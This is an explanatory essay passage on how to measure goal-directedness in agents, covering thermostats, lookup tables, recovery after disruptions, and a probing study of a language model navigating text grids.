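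The result also depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. For example, the replay of ten rightward moves gets the maximum score for the goal of making ten rightward moves. If an agent receives instructions, the variables have to include the instruction too. Otherwise, an agent that faithfully follows changing requests may seem only weakly goal-directed.

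Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such choice of variables is objective. They imagine a mouse beside a black hole, which swallows it whichever way it runs, so even random running is optimal for reaching the hole. This is an extreme form of passive stability, and the measure correctly gives it a score of zero, because every direction leads to the same utility and knowing the goal doesn't help predict which way the mouse will run. They also ask how finely to specify a goal, which is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. Replacing the cheese partway through the run would distinguish some of these possibilities, but an experimenter can always think of a more specific goal.

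### The thermostat and the lookup table

The main objection to treating recovery as evidence of a goal is that very simple systems also recover. A thermostat passes a replay control because it responds when someone opens a window, which a heater on a fixed timer wouldn't do. But a thermostat considers no alternatives and has no plan.

A lookup table can do the same for a more complicated task. Witty and colleagues describe a small grid where an agent starts in a fixed place and moves right at every step, either straight or diagonally, until it reaches a goal square. The agent learns a separate value for each action in each square. If it explores enough, it can visit every reachable square during training and learn the best move from each. The agent will then recover from any push to a reachable square. Witty and colleagues point out that most observers still wouldn't say the agent generalises.

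People who define optimization by its outcomes, as Flint does, can accept both examples. For them, the thermostat with its room, or the table with its grid, steers towards a small set of states from a larger one, and how it does so is a separate question. This definition is useful in practice because, if a system returns to its target after every kind of interference, anyone who wants to stop it has the same problem whether it searches, follows a rule or looks up the answer.

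The reply justifies a claim about what the system will do under the conditions tested, but not under new conditions, where its behaviour depends on the mechanism. A thermostat fails if its controls are reversed, and so does the policy that steps towards 10, but a system that could learn how its actions work might notice the change and adapt. Critics of outcome-based definitions argue that this ability to cope with an unfamiliar world distinguishes an agent from a mere regulator.

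A wide enough range of disruptions can, in practice, rule out a table of reactions. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent and target can occupy 9,900 combinations of different squares, few enough to store in a table. If each of the other 98 squares may also contain a wall, each combination has 2^98 possible layouts, or about 3 × 10^29. No agent can visit them all in training, so one that reliably gets round randomly placed walls must have learned something more general than a table of reactions.

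An agent can get round many walls without search, by heading for the target and following the edge of any obstacle in its way until the path is clear. To find evidence of search, an experimenter would need obstacles on which simple rules like this fail and planning succeeds, and ideally some access to the agent's internal workings.

### When an agent with a goal fails

Inferring from an agent's failure that it has no goal is no safer than inferring from its success that it has one. For example, a person can miss a train they wanted to catch.

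An agent may fail to recover because it lacks the necessary skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's abilities separately, then works out how well the agent could do if it used them fully. Suppose a robot arm turns towards a moved block 90 per cent of the time and, when it starts beside the block's new position, grasps the block 50 per cent of the time. If the two abilities are independent, an arm that used both fully would recover 45 per cent of the time. A recovery rate of 44 per cent would therefore not be a sign of weak pursuit, but lack of skill would not explain a rate of 10 per cent.

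A push may also leave the target too far away to be worth reaching. Suppose an agent on the number line gains 20 for reaching 10 and loses 1 for every step. After a push from 5 to 2 it should continue, because eight steps earn it a net 12. After a push to −15 it would need 25 steps, so it does better to stay where it is. Stopping there therefore doesn't show that it never had the target as a goal. Raising the reward to 40 would help show why it stopped, provided that the agent can tell the reward has changed. An agent that stopped because the reward was too small should set off again, while one that had never learned what to do at −15 would stay put.

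Misperception is harder to identify from outside, because an agent that is wrong about where it is may make moves that look senseless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect it by examining the agent's internal activity. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model wasn't relying on a particular direction or corner.

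In one variant, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. In another, there was a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Some of its success with the door may therefore come from a habit of collecting keys rather than from pursuing the goal by an indirect route.

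Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It often placed the agent or the goal on the wrong square, but on average less than two squares away. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers call this figure "recovery", but it does not measure a return after a disruption. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness, and that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether an agent has a goal.

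The conclusion is plausible, but the 57.9 per cent figure is only limited support for it. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so even a random move would often be optimal on the reconstructed map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one did, which suggests that the probe misses some of the model's information about the grid. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. The researchers can read a map from the model's activity, but they have not shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

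The study is part of Project Telos, which aims to develop methods for detecting goals in AI systems. The published experiments change the grid before the agent sets off. The project's plans include making changes partway through an episode by adding walls, moving the goal square and teleporting the agent.

Using a probe during these disruptions could help explain individual failures. If the agent walks the wrong way after a teleport and the probe still places it on its old square, the agent has probably misperceived its position. If the probe places both the agent and the goal correctly and the agent still walks away, it may be heading somewhere else, and the experimenter can move other objects to find out where.
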